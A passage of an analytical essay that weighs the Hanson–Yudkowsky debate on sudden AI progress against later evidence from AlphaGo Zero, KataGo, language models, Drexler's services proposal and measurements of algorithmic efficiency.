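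Some researchers still want a successor to Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) says that the goal of a comprehensive, multipurpose knowledge resource persists in the field. Such a resource could be useful to an AI that already has common sense, even though Cyc did not produce such an AI.

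## AlphaGo Zero and its successors

Cyc's developers spent decades writing down what people know. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did nearly the opposite with the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and within days was stronger than any human player. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate, but Hanson disagreed.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Programmers had written good rules of thumb for judging chess positions, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had done this for Go.

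### Human games, two networks and a search

AlphaGo, the first version, learned a great deal from people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, built it as follows:

1. They trained a "policy network" to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players. It guessed the next move correctly 57% of the time, when the best earlier system managed 44%. The training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).
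2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself for a day, and the training favoured moves that led to wins. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. The copy played millions more games against itself. From these the team took 30 million positions, each from a different game, and trained a "value network" to predict who would win.
4. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead. It followed promising moves until it reached a position it had not examined, and then estimated who was winning. Half of this estimate came from the value network and half from finishing the game very quickly with a much cruder policy. After many such trials, it played the move it had tried most often.

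The search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger copy, presumably because people consider a wider variety of moves. AlphaGo's programmers also chose facts to compute from the board and give to it, such as how many empty points each group of stones touched. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, a feat that observers had thought at least a decade away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1.

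### One cycle of self-play

Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that they wanted to do without human knowledge because it can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games, the handcrafted features and the quick playouts. They also merged the two networks into one that outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

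This network starts with random settings, so at first it plays nonsense. It improves by repeating a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the move keeps leading to good positions, so the search spends 60% of its simulations on it.
2. The program chooses its move using these new percentages, and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules determine the winner.
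3. It stores each position with the search's percentages and the eventual winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to fit these records, so that next time it gives the move something closer to 60% and predicts the winner more accurately.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and produces the next 25,000 games.

In step 4, training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of z. For each move a, π(a) is the share of the search spent on it and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. Another small term keeps the network's settings from growing too large. The cycle works because the search plays much better than the network does alone, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate.

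After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Version | Human games in training | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
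|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo Fan** (October 2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| **AlphaGo Lee** (March 2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| **AlphaGo Master** (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| **AlphaGo Zero** (October 2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero also beat Master 89–11 in a match. Master shared AlphaGo Zero's new design but still used human games and handcrafted features. Its Elo rating was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's, while AlphaGo Zero's was only 327 points above Master's. Most of the gain over AlphaGo Lee therefore probably came from the better design rather than from discarding human knowledge.

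In a separate experiment, two changes to the network design each raised playing strength by about 600 points, enough to win about 97% of games. One change merged the two networks into one, and the other adopted residual networks, in which signals can skip layers. Architecture mattered a great deal in Go, though DeepMind took residual networks from published research on image recognition.

### Chess, shogi and Atari games

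*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a new program called AlphaZero. Its settings were the same for every game, except that the amount of random exploration depended on the number of legal moves. The team used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and another 64 to train the networks.

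AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against each. It won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew two and lost eight against Elmo. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. Stockfish relied on features that experts had refined for years, and it examined 70 million positions a second, compared with 80,000 for AlphaZero.

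AlphaZero still needed a game's exact rules to search ahead. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced the rules inside the search with a model it learned for itself. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a set of numbers. Another predicts how these numbers change after each possible action, and a third uses them to predict good moves and the eventual result. The numbers don't have to describe the board or screen, as long as the predictions are right.

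MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also outscored human testers on 51 of 57 Atari games. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not test it on games with hidden information, such as poker.

### The 2017 exchange

Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that, as he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains in many fields at once. But AlphaGo Zero discarded the tactics and opening sequences that Go players had developed over centuries, and it played better. Hanson had also expected AI to need many components from a market of specialised companies, but one laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero from a few simple parts.

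Yudkowsky was struck by the speed as well. Within about two years, Go programs went from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any person. They did this without the self-improvement he had based most of his case for foom on. He admitted he had lost money betting against such fast progress.

Hanson replied that he had never claimed people had found every simple general tool. Computer scientists have long had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs in many fields, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He counted AlphaGo Zero as one more. In his experience, most software solves problems with combinations of such tools, which are so complex that managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. For a foom, one team would have to find a last simple tool powerful enough to beat the rest of the world combined. Hanson saw no sign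 that AlphaGo Zero was close to that. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the broadest capable systems, such as the human brain.

In 2018 Hanson added that one large advance in AI should hardly change estimates of how often advances of each size occur, just as one big earthquake should hardly change such estimates for earthquakes. Two large advances in a row, he said, would be stronger evidence. When Yudkowsky asked what would change his mind, short of the world ending, Hanson also offered his test of citations.

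### Where the knowledge came from

Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo Zero didn't need people's knowledge of Go. But it still had to learn a great deal, which it did by playing 4.9 million games. A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many. In 2008 Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person. AlphaGo Zero needed far more, and it learned quickly because a computer can play Go so fast.

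That was possible because Go has exact rules and a clear winner. A company can't try 4.9 million business strategies in three days and see which ones succeed. MuZero reduced the need for rules but still needed extensive practice. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or about ten years of continuous play. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to language models, most successfully on tasks where a program can check the answers.

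Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. He suspected that Hanson's side would now rely on the assumption that learning about the outside world is slow, however fast an AI can think. He wanted them to state this assumption and watch for evidence against it, because a mistake could be disastrous. His request was reasonable, but the assumption was not arbitrary.

DeepMind also had to train a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for each of chess, shogi and Go, so the method was general but each network could play only one game. Hanson's comparison with fitting a line to data is fair in this respect, because people can use that method in any field but have to fit a new line each time. But AlphaZero beat chess programs that were the kind of complex combination Hanson had in mind. A simple tool can evidently replace a complicated system in a narrow field, which makes it less safe to assume that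 the same could never happen in a broad one.

### How much one advance should count

Hanson's earthquake argument depends on how much someone knows beforehand. Suppose an advance like AlphaGo Zero has a 20% chance of occurring in any decade if AI progress is ordinary, and a 60% chance if it is unusually lumpy. Seeing one then triples the odds that progress is lumpy. Someone who thought lumpy progress was 20% likely should raise their estimate to 43%, and a second such advance in the next decade should raise it to 69%. But someone who started at 1%, because of extensive evidence from other technologies, should raise their estimate only to 3% and then 8%. AlphaZero and MuZero are poor candidates for the second advance, since they extended AlphaGo Zero's method.

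It is also unclear how far AlphaGo departed from the trend in Go strength. Running on one machine, it gave Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, four free moves and still won 77% of their games. This suggests a lead of four or five amateur ranks. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on many machines and was about one rank stronger. Go programs had gained roughly a rank a year since 2006, when programmers began using this kind of tree search, so AlphaGo was perhaps five years ahead.

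AlphaGo Zero came two years later and was another 2,041 Elo points stronger. At about 230 points to a rank, that is nine more ranks, which would put it about twelve years ahead of the old trend. This estimate is rough because the conversion between Elo points and ranks may not hold far above human level. Go strength broke from its trend over two years and four versions, none of which was ten years ahead of the one before. Some of the gain came from DeepMind's large computers.

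Some people thought the jump was instead in one system's ability to play many games. AI Impacts asked whether anyone had been trying to improve this ability, but did not investigate. Researchers had held competitions in general game playing since 2005, in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before playing it. They also used Atari games to test whether one learning method could master dozens of different tasks.

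AlphaZero's improvement doesn't quite fit either measure. Programs in the competitions had far less time to prepare, and nobody expected them to beat the specialised champions. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. The Atari games allow a direct comparison. MuZero's median score there was 2,041% of the human level, only 6% higher than the best earlier method's 1,921%, although MuZero needed about half as much play.

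### KataGo's small improvements

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) showed that AlphaZero's method could be made much more efficient. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. Wu's program, KataGo, surpassed it after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

To see where the savings came from, Wu removed one group of changes at a time and measured how much longer KataGo then took to reach the same strength.

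| Change | Useful beyond Go? | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will hold each point | Partly | 1.65 times |
| Letting each part of the network use information from the whole board | Yes | 1.60 times |
| Adding Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | No | 1.55 times |
| Searching deeply on some moves and quickly on others | Yes | 1.37 times |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | Yes | 1.30 times |
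| Making the search try unlikely moves, but not training on the bad ones | Yes | 1.25 times |

Multiplied together, these factors come to about 9.1. Wu thought this was an underestimate because several changes helped more as training went on, and he attributed some of the remaining difference to implementation. The largest saving is a factor of only 1.65, which fits Hanson's picture of many modest advances. Two of the changes also restored some of the Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had left out. However, all six changes improve the self-play cycle and would have been worth little without it.

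KataGo is also evidence about whether one team can stay ahead. Yudkowsky had suggested that nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero, because Google had special chips or DeepMind had private expertise. Within two years, Facebook, a group of volunteers and Wu had all built superhuman programs of the same kind. They could do so partly because DeepMind had published its method, so a more secretive laboratory might have kept its lead for longer.

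### Strategies that beat superhuman programs

KataGo became far stronger than any human player, but it loses to a program that human amateurs can beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained this program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a version playing at superhuman strength. The program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late. The strategy also works on other strong Go programs, and a person can learn it and win without a computer's help.

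A competent human player can see that such a ring is in danger by applying the ordinary rule for capturing stones. KataGo seems to have learned to judge the positions its own games produce extremely well, but without gaining a fully general understanding of when a group is safe. So a general learning method can produce knowledge with surprising gaps, even within one game with simple rules.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that showed the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers still beat the retrained program. One won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 by using a different trick that makes KataGo repeatedly give away two stones. This attack works less well when KataGo searches for longer, but a human expert can copy it too.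 The researchers also tried repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a network with a different architecture, but newly trained attackers beat both.

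## Language models in place of specialised systems

DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game, but one language model can translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions. Researchers used to build a different system for each of these jobs, and often several systems for different parts of one job. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, combined more than a hundred techniques for interpreting clues and for finding and scoring possible answers. Hanson cited Watson that year as a success that came from integrating many small contributions.

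### Translation before and after

Until 2016 Google Translate relied mainly on phrase-based translation. Engineers built a German-to-English system of this kind roughly as follows:

1. They collected millions of sentences that people had already translated, such as speeches in the European Parliament.
2. A program worked out which words matched in each pair of sentences.
3. Another program used the matches to compile a table of German phrases and their possible English translations, with a probability for each.
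4. Separately, a simple language model counted which short sequences of words were common in English.
5. To translate a new sentence, a search program tried many ways of splitting it into phrases, translating them and reordering them. It kept the version with the best combined score.

A phrase-by-phrase translation of "Ich habe den Bericht gelesen" gives "I have the report read". The language model scores "I have read the report" much higher, because "have read the" is far more common in English than "the report read", so the search moves the verb. Engineers often added components for names, numbers and long German compound nouns, and had to repeat much of the work for each additional language pair.

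In 2016 Google began replacing this pipeline with a neural network trained end to end, meaning that training adjusts all its parts together to improve the final translation. In Google's tests, the network made about 60% fewer errors than the pipeline on several language pairs, but it could still only translate.

A user can ask a current language model for a translation, then ask the same model to summarise the text or turn its figures into a chart. At an annual translation competition in 2024, the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine of 11 language pairs. In December 2025 Google announced that it was bringing its own general-purpose model, Gemini, into Google Translate, which it still offers as a separate product.

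### How one recipe covers many tasks

The recipe combines a network design called the transformer, training to predict text, and further tuning. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and tested it mainly on translation.

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention can add information from earlier tokens to a token's list. In "Anna ran because she was late", for example, attention can add information about Anna to the list for "she".

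To do this, the layer computes three new lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, which gives each of them a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and adds up the values in those proportions. In symbols, the result is:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns each score s into e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the scores, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 88% and 12%. A small network then processes each token's result separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

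Training adjusts the network's settings so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. If "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" and the model gave it a probability of 10%, the loss on that token is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. At 50%, the loss would be about 0.7. A model's pretraining loss is its average loss per token over a large amount of text it has not seen.

Learning to predict text teaches a model many tasks because people's writing already contains examples of them, such as articles with summaries, programs with comments, and questions with answers. A model that can do the task will predict the second part of each pair better. In 2019 OpenAI got its model GPT-2 to summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") at the end, although by the usual measure the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from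 the article. GPT-3, released in 2020, was over a hundred times larger and could often pick up a task from a few examples in the request.

A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on answers written by people, then use reinforcement learning to favour answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, people preferred the answers of a model tuned this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

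### Drexler's AI services

The year before GPT-3 came out, Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general ability would come from a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited task, which would eventually cover everything people want done. One service would develop new ones. The whole system would then be generally intelligent, because it could acquire any new ability, even if no single agent in it was.

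Drexler used translation as his example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. He pointed out that translation systems already learned from open-ended text and that wide knowledge of the world could improve them. He accepted that end-to-end training was powerful, but he thought it was limited in scope and that the best way to build broad abilities was to combine well-focused ones.

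Hanson reviewed the proposal favourably in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. He distinguished the lumpiness of innovation, which he had argued about with Yudkowsky, from the lumpiness of tasks. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several services would make it much less efficient. He compared this to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. Firms do better to make things that need close coordination with their main decisions, and to buy most of the rest. Marx and Engels had expected each industry to end up with one dominant monopolist, but most scholars today don't expect even unregulated firms to grow that large. Hanson thought people who expected one giant AI were making a similar mistake.

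He quoted several critics. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected services to come first because structured systems need less computing power. But Shah thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end systems work best wherever they are possible, so a single general agent would eventually do most tasks better. Another argued that merging services would be more efficient because many would need similar faculties, and that combining modules to handle a new task would itself take a broad understanding of the world. Peter McCluskey, who was only mildly persuaded by Drexler, observed that modularity seems less important in machine learning than in ordinary software.

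Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need a lot more.

### Single models and separate systems in 2026

The critics were mostly right about language tasks. Translation went through the sequence that Shah described, from a pipeline to an end-to-end translator to a general model. This seems to be because different language tasks rely on the same faculties. Someone translating a contract needs to know what the clauses mean, and so does someone summarising it or answering questions about it. In Hanson's terms, these tasks need such close coordination that it is more efficient to "make" them all inside one network.

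But language models also use many separate services. In tool calling, a model writes a request in a fixed format, another program carries it out, and the model continues with the result. The tool may be a search engine, a calculator or a database. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, described long sequences of such calls as the most important characteristic of any current model. This looks like Drexler's proposal, except that a general model chooses the tools and decides what to do with their output. The unnamed critic had expected that combining services would require broad understanding, and developers have given that job to their broadest systems.

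Teams of agents are weaker evidence for Drexler than they may seem. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one Claude model plans an investigation and gives parts of it to several others, which search at the same time. In an internal test, the system did 90% better than its lead model working alone. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. All of its models were general ones that differed mainly in their instructions and had no separate specialist knowledge.

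The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 is a similar case. It sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned for longer. Both models could handle almost any subject, so the router's main purpose was to save computing power on easy questions.

Some fields still use specialised systems. Biologists predict protein structures with AlphaFold and its relatives, and the European weather centre ECMWF has run a dedicated AI forecasting model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The protein models learn from measured structures and output coordinates, while the weather model learns from decades of weather records and outputs maps of temperature and wind. Training on more internet text would not obviously help with either task.

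Driving falls between the two. In December 2025 Waymo described a system in which one component quickly combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and another, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. General knowledge is evidently useful for driving, but a car also needs to react quickly and measure distances exactly.

Drexler was therefore right that specialised systems would remain, but wrong that broad ability would come mainly from combining them. Even the specialised systems only partly support his view, because AlphaFold and ECMWF's model share much of their method with language models, including forms of attention, but are trained on different data.

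Hanson's forecast about structure has a mixed record too. Products that use language models have acquired a lot of structure, including tools, stored notes and programs that check the output. The networks themselves have changed less. Most are still stacks of similar layers, although they can do far more than the models of 2019.

### Scoring the debate

The 2023 LessWrong retrospective went through the debate's predictions one by one. For each, its author asked which debater's view would have made later events more surprising.

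| Question | Who did better | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | Cyc still had customers |
| Would AI arrive before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky | Both had been very unsure about timing |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson | Developers often retrain from scratch |
| Do better methods spread between projects? | Hanson | A commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky's point |
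| Does AI need enormous computing power? | Hanson | Running a trained model takes far less than training it |
| Does AI need what people already know? | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | AlphaGo Zero did without it |
| Do simple designs work across many fields? | Unclear | Yudkowsky had not clearly predicted it |

The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though a reader who weighted the questions differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. The question about computing power counted heavily. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one.

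DeepMind's StarCraft II program needed human data to start learning, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself, helped by rewards and some fixed rules that its programmers had written. The retrospective was wrong to state that neither could learn without starting from human data. Language models are better evidence for Hanson's view of human knowledge, because they learn mostly from what people have written.

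Commenters disagreed with the verdicts in both directions. One thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work at all, since he had admired Cyc. Another thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to dismiss large, crude neural networks but that the rest of his argument could be repaired. The same commenter could not see how to defend Hanson's argument. A third said that if people still argue over how to score a prediction after its time has passed, it may never have been much of a prediction. That remark seems fair to both men, who were mainly arguing about an event that had not happened yet.

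Yudkowsky has judged the debate very differently. In 2020, after GPT-3 produced a small working app from a short description, he claimed a substantial victory over Hanson's model, because nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to do that. In 2021 he said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He had been very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs to start generalising, and by how fast such systems improve with more computing power.

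Yudkowsky later added that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields, whereas he himself had pointed out that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". The retrospective's author searched the debate for that argument and could not find it. Yudkowsky had predicted there that an AI able to do biology research could learn many other jobs, but an AI with that breadth could still be complex.

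In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which he thought were close to Christiano's. He also recognised that, because AI had made large gains without self-improvement, it might now spend some time at impressive levels, short of superintelligence, before any foom began. He still holds the older view, though. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, roughly the first two-thirds of the book repeats the case he and others made between 2005 and 2008.

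In January 2026 Hanson pointed to insurance as an answer to automation, under a scheme he sets out in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. The scheme would split a fund of shares, bonds and property into two claims, one of which pays only if robots take most jobs by a certain date. His suggested trigger is a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. If traders thought this had a 5% chance, a worker might pay about $5 for a claim on $100 of assets. Nobody would have to settle how intelligence works to use the scheme, and the claim's price would be a forecast of sudden change.

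### A short rule and a large model

Much of the disagreement over who won depends on whether "simple" describes the learning rule or the trained model. The learning rule is simple enough to fit in a short program. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines a transformer in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more, very roughly 25 kilobytes in all, though companies need far more code to prepare data and keep thousands of processors working together. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, once trained, has 405 billion settings. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than 30 million times the size of nanoGPT's code. Meta obtained those settings by training the model on about 15 trillion tokens of text.

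Yudkowsky's verdict is reasonable as a judgment of how complicated a design people had to invent, but Hanson's view fits better with how much content the finished system holds.

In 2007, researchers at Google trained a language model on up to two trillion tokens, more than six times as many as GPT-3 later learned from. Their model only recorded how often sequences of up to five words occurred. It made translations more fluent, but it could not answer questions or write programs. Those abilities required a better way to learn from text, not just a vast amount of it.

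The other result comes from OpenAI's 2021 work on programming. GPT-3 solved none of 164 short programming problems. Codex, a smaller model of the same family trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code, solved 29% of them at the first attempt. The network's basic design had not changed, so the improvement came from the additional content. This also qualifies Yudkowsky's 2020 claim of victory, because GPT-3 could produce a simple app but could not yet program well.

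Neither man foresaw this combination. Yudkowsky underestimated how much data AI would need, and Hanson underestimated how soon it could learn from ordinary prose. Hanson came closer to foreseeing it in 2011, when he cited the computer scientist Peter Norvig on how massive data beats elegant theories, but he presented this as a reason to give new architecture little credit. He also expected most content to be modular, but a language model's knowledge is spread across its parameters.

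## How large the separate improvements to language models have been

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how many insights a mind needs, but they had no agreed way to measure an insight. With language models, researchers can measure the effect of a single difference by training two models that differ only in that respect and comparing how well they predict the same text.

### Loss, perplexity and scaling laws

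Researchers usually measure these improvements by pretraining loss, a model's average loss per token of unseen text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model with a perplexity of 15 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Some developers report log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

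Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to real models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put E at 1.9 and b at 0.093 for a modern transformer.

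If a model has a loss of 2.9, of which 1.9 is unavoidable, ten times as much computation multiplies the avoidable 1.0 by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81. The loss falls to 2.71, and the perplexity falls from 18 to 15. Halving the avoidable loss would take about 1,700 times as much computation. These conversions are very sensitive to the exponent b, which is 0.093 here. DeepMind researchers estimated it at 0.154 in 2022, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. With that value, halving the avoidable loss takes only about 90 times as much computation.

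Suppose a new training method reaches a loss of 2.71 with the original amount of computation. It has reduced the computation needed by a factor of ten. Algorithmic progress, in this sense, is the fall in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Savings multiply, so two unrelated methods that save factors of two and three save a factor of six together. Researchers therefore use logarithms to work out each method's share of the total.

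### What the gains consist of

The early studies measured the total gain from better algorithms. In 2013 Grace reviewed decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown quote her review and report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

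A 22,000-fold gain in efficiency could come from about fourteen separate doublings or from a single advance. To find out which, Gundlach and colleagues trained a small transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. They tested five kinds of component, including the optimiser, which adjusts the network's settings during training, and the method of encoding each token's position in the text. None of the newer components cut the computation needed by as much as half, and the choice of schedule for reducing the size of the adjustments made almost no difference.

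The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates together, along with the benefit of using a transformer at all, predicted a 21.7-fold saving over the older kind of network, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold. Several small advances evidently provide some of the same savings, so combining the gains that separate papers report will exaggerate progress.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and extended the curves to the scale of a leading 2023 model.

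| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| **From LSTMs to transformers** | 352 times | 72% |
| **Better balance of model size and data** | 3.7 times | 16% |
| **All the smaller changes they counted** | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Together** | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the usual design for language models before 2017. It reads one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token directly.

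The second change corrected earlier advice on how to divide computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, advised developers with ten times more computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that each should grow by about 3.2 times. Kaplan's group had erred partly because it worked with small models. The estimated saving of 3.7 times applies to developers who followed the earlier advice exactly, and nobody knows how many did.

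The two large changes therefore make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Ho's total is 6.5 times theirs. Even if small advances accounted for that entire factor of 6.5, the two large changes would still make up about 72% of Ho's total. The gap may also be smaller than this, since another researcher, Whitfill, has argued that Ho's figure could be about ten times too high.

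The extrapolation is a bigger worry. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The curves start at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10^22, roughly a million times as many. Few people have studied how LSTMs scale, so better tuning might shrink the factor of 352 considerably. When Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the ranking is fairly safe, though the exact figure is not.

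They also ran no experiments on the choice of training text. Most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but one newer collection may be ten times better. Patel and Han titled a September 2026 piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". If they are right about recent years, this supports Hanson's view, because better training text is better content.

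### Advances that grow with scale

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small models and grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of leading models in 2017.

This happens when two designs have different exponents. Suppose an old design and a new one start with the same avoidable loss, and each tenfold increase in computation cuts it by 13% for the old design and 19% for the new one. After the first tenfold increase, the new design can match the old one with about 2.2 times less computation. Each further tenfold increase multiplies that advantage by 2.2, even if nobody improves the new design. After six increases, when both designs have a million times their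 starting computation, the advantage is 2.2^6, or about 110 times.

By contrast, a transformer with four of its modern components reverted to older versions had almost the same scaling exponent as a modern one, so these smaller changes saved about the same factor of compute at every size.

Hanson's claim that most of the value of innovation lies in many small advances therefore looks right for small models but wrong for large ones. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain from algorithmic progress at only about 20 times, less than the gain from ten years of better chips. At the scale where companies now work, a single change of architecture outweighs everything else they measured. That change accounts for a far larger share of the gain than Hanson found for any one advance in locomotives.

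The transformer, however, combined several techniques that existed before 2017, including attention, connections that skip layers, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Counting these separately would make progress look less lumpy. The benefit also arrived slowly. Computing budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the transformer's lead over LSTMs grew with them, so one large advance produced years of fairly steady gains. Lasers developed in the same way, from a single core that people scaled up.

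At a fixed, small scale, progress still looks much as Hanson described it. In a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. According to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from nanogpt*, 36 contributors have set 77 records and cut the training time 31-fold, so the average record cut the time by only about 4%. One early record, however, came from a breakthrough, an optimiser named Muon that developers later used in very large models. The contest also began with a transformer, so it doesn't measure the gain from the transformer itself, the largest advance of all, and there is no list of failed ideas.

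Researchers without much computing power may overlook an advance if it looks minor in small tests. Some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. A small, isolated team would therefore have trouble finding such advances and would not benefit much from them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the point to AI that does AI research. In the usual model, an AI's capability is the quality of its algorithms multiplied by the computation used to train it. If automated researchers improved the algorithms 100-fold while computation grew tenfold, capability would rise 1,000-fold. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only to the extent that there is enough computation to exploit them, so capability would rise only tenfold. The real effect is probably in between, since the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped at every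 size. A sudden improvement in algorithms would still take longer to have its full effect than the usual model implies.

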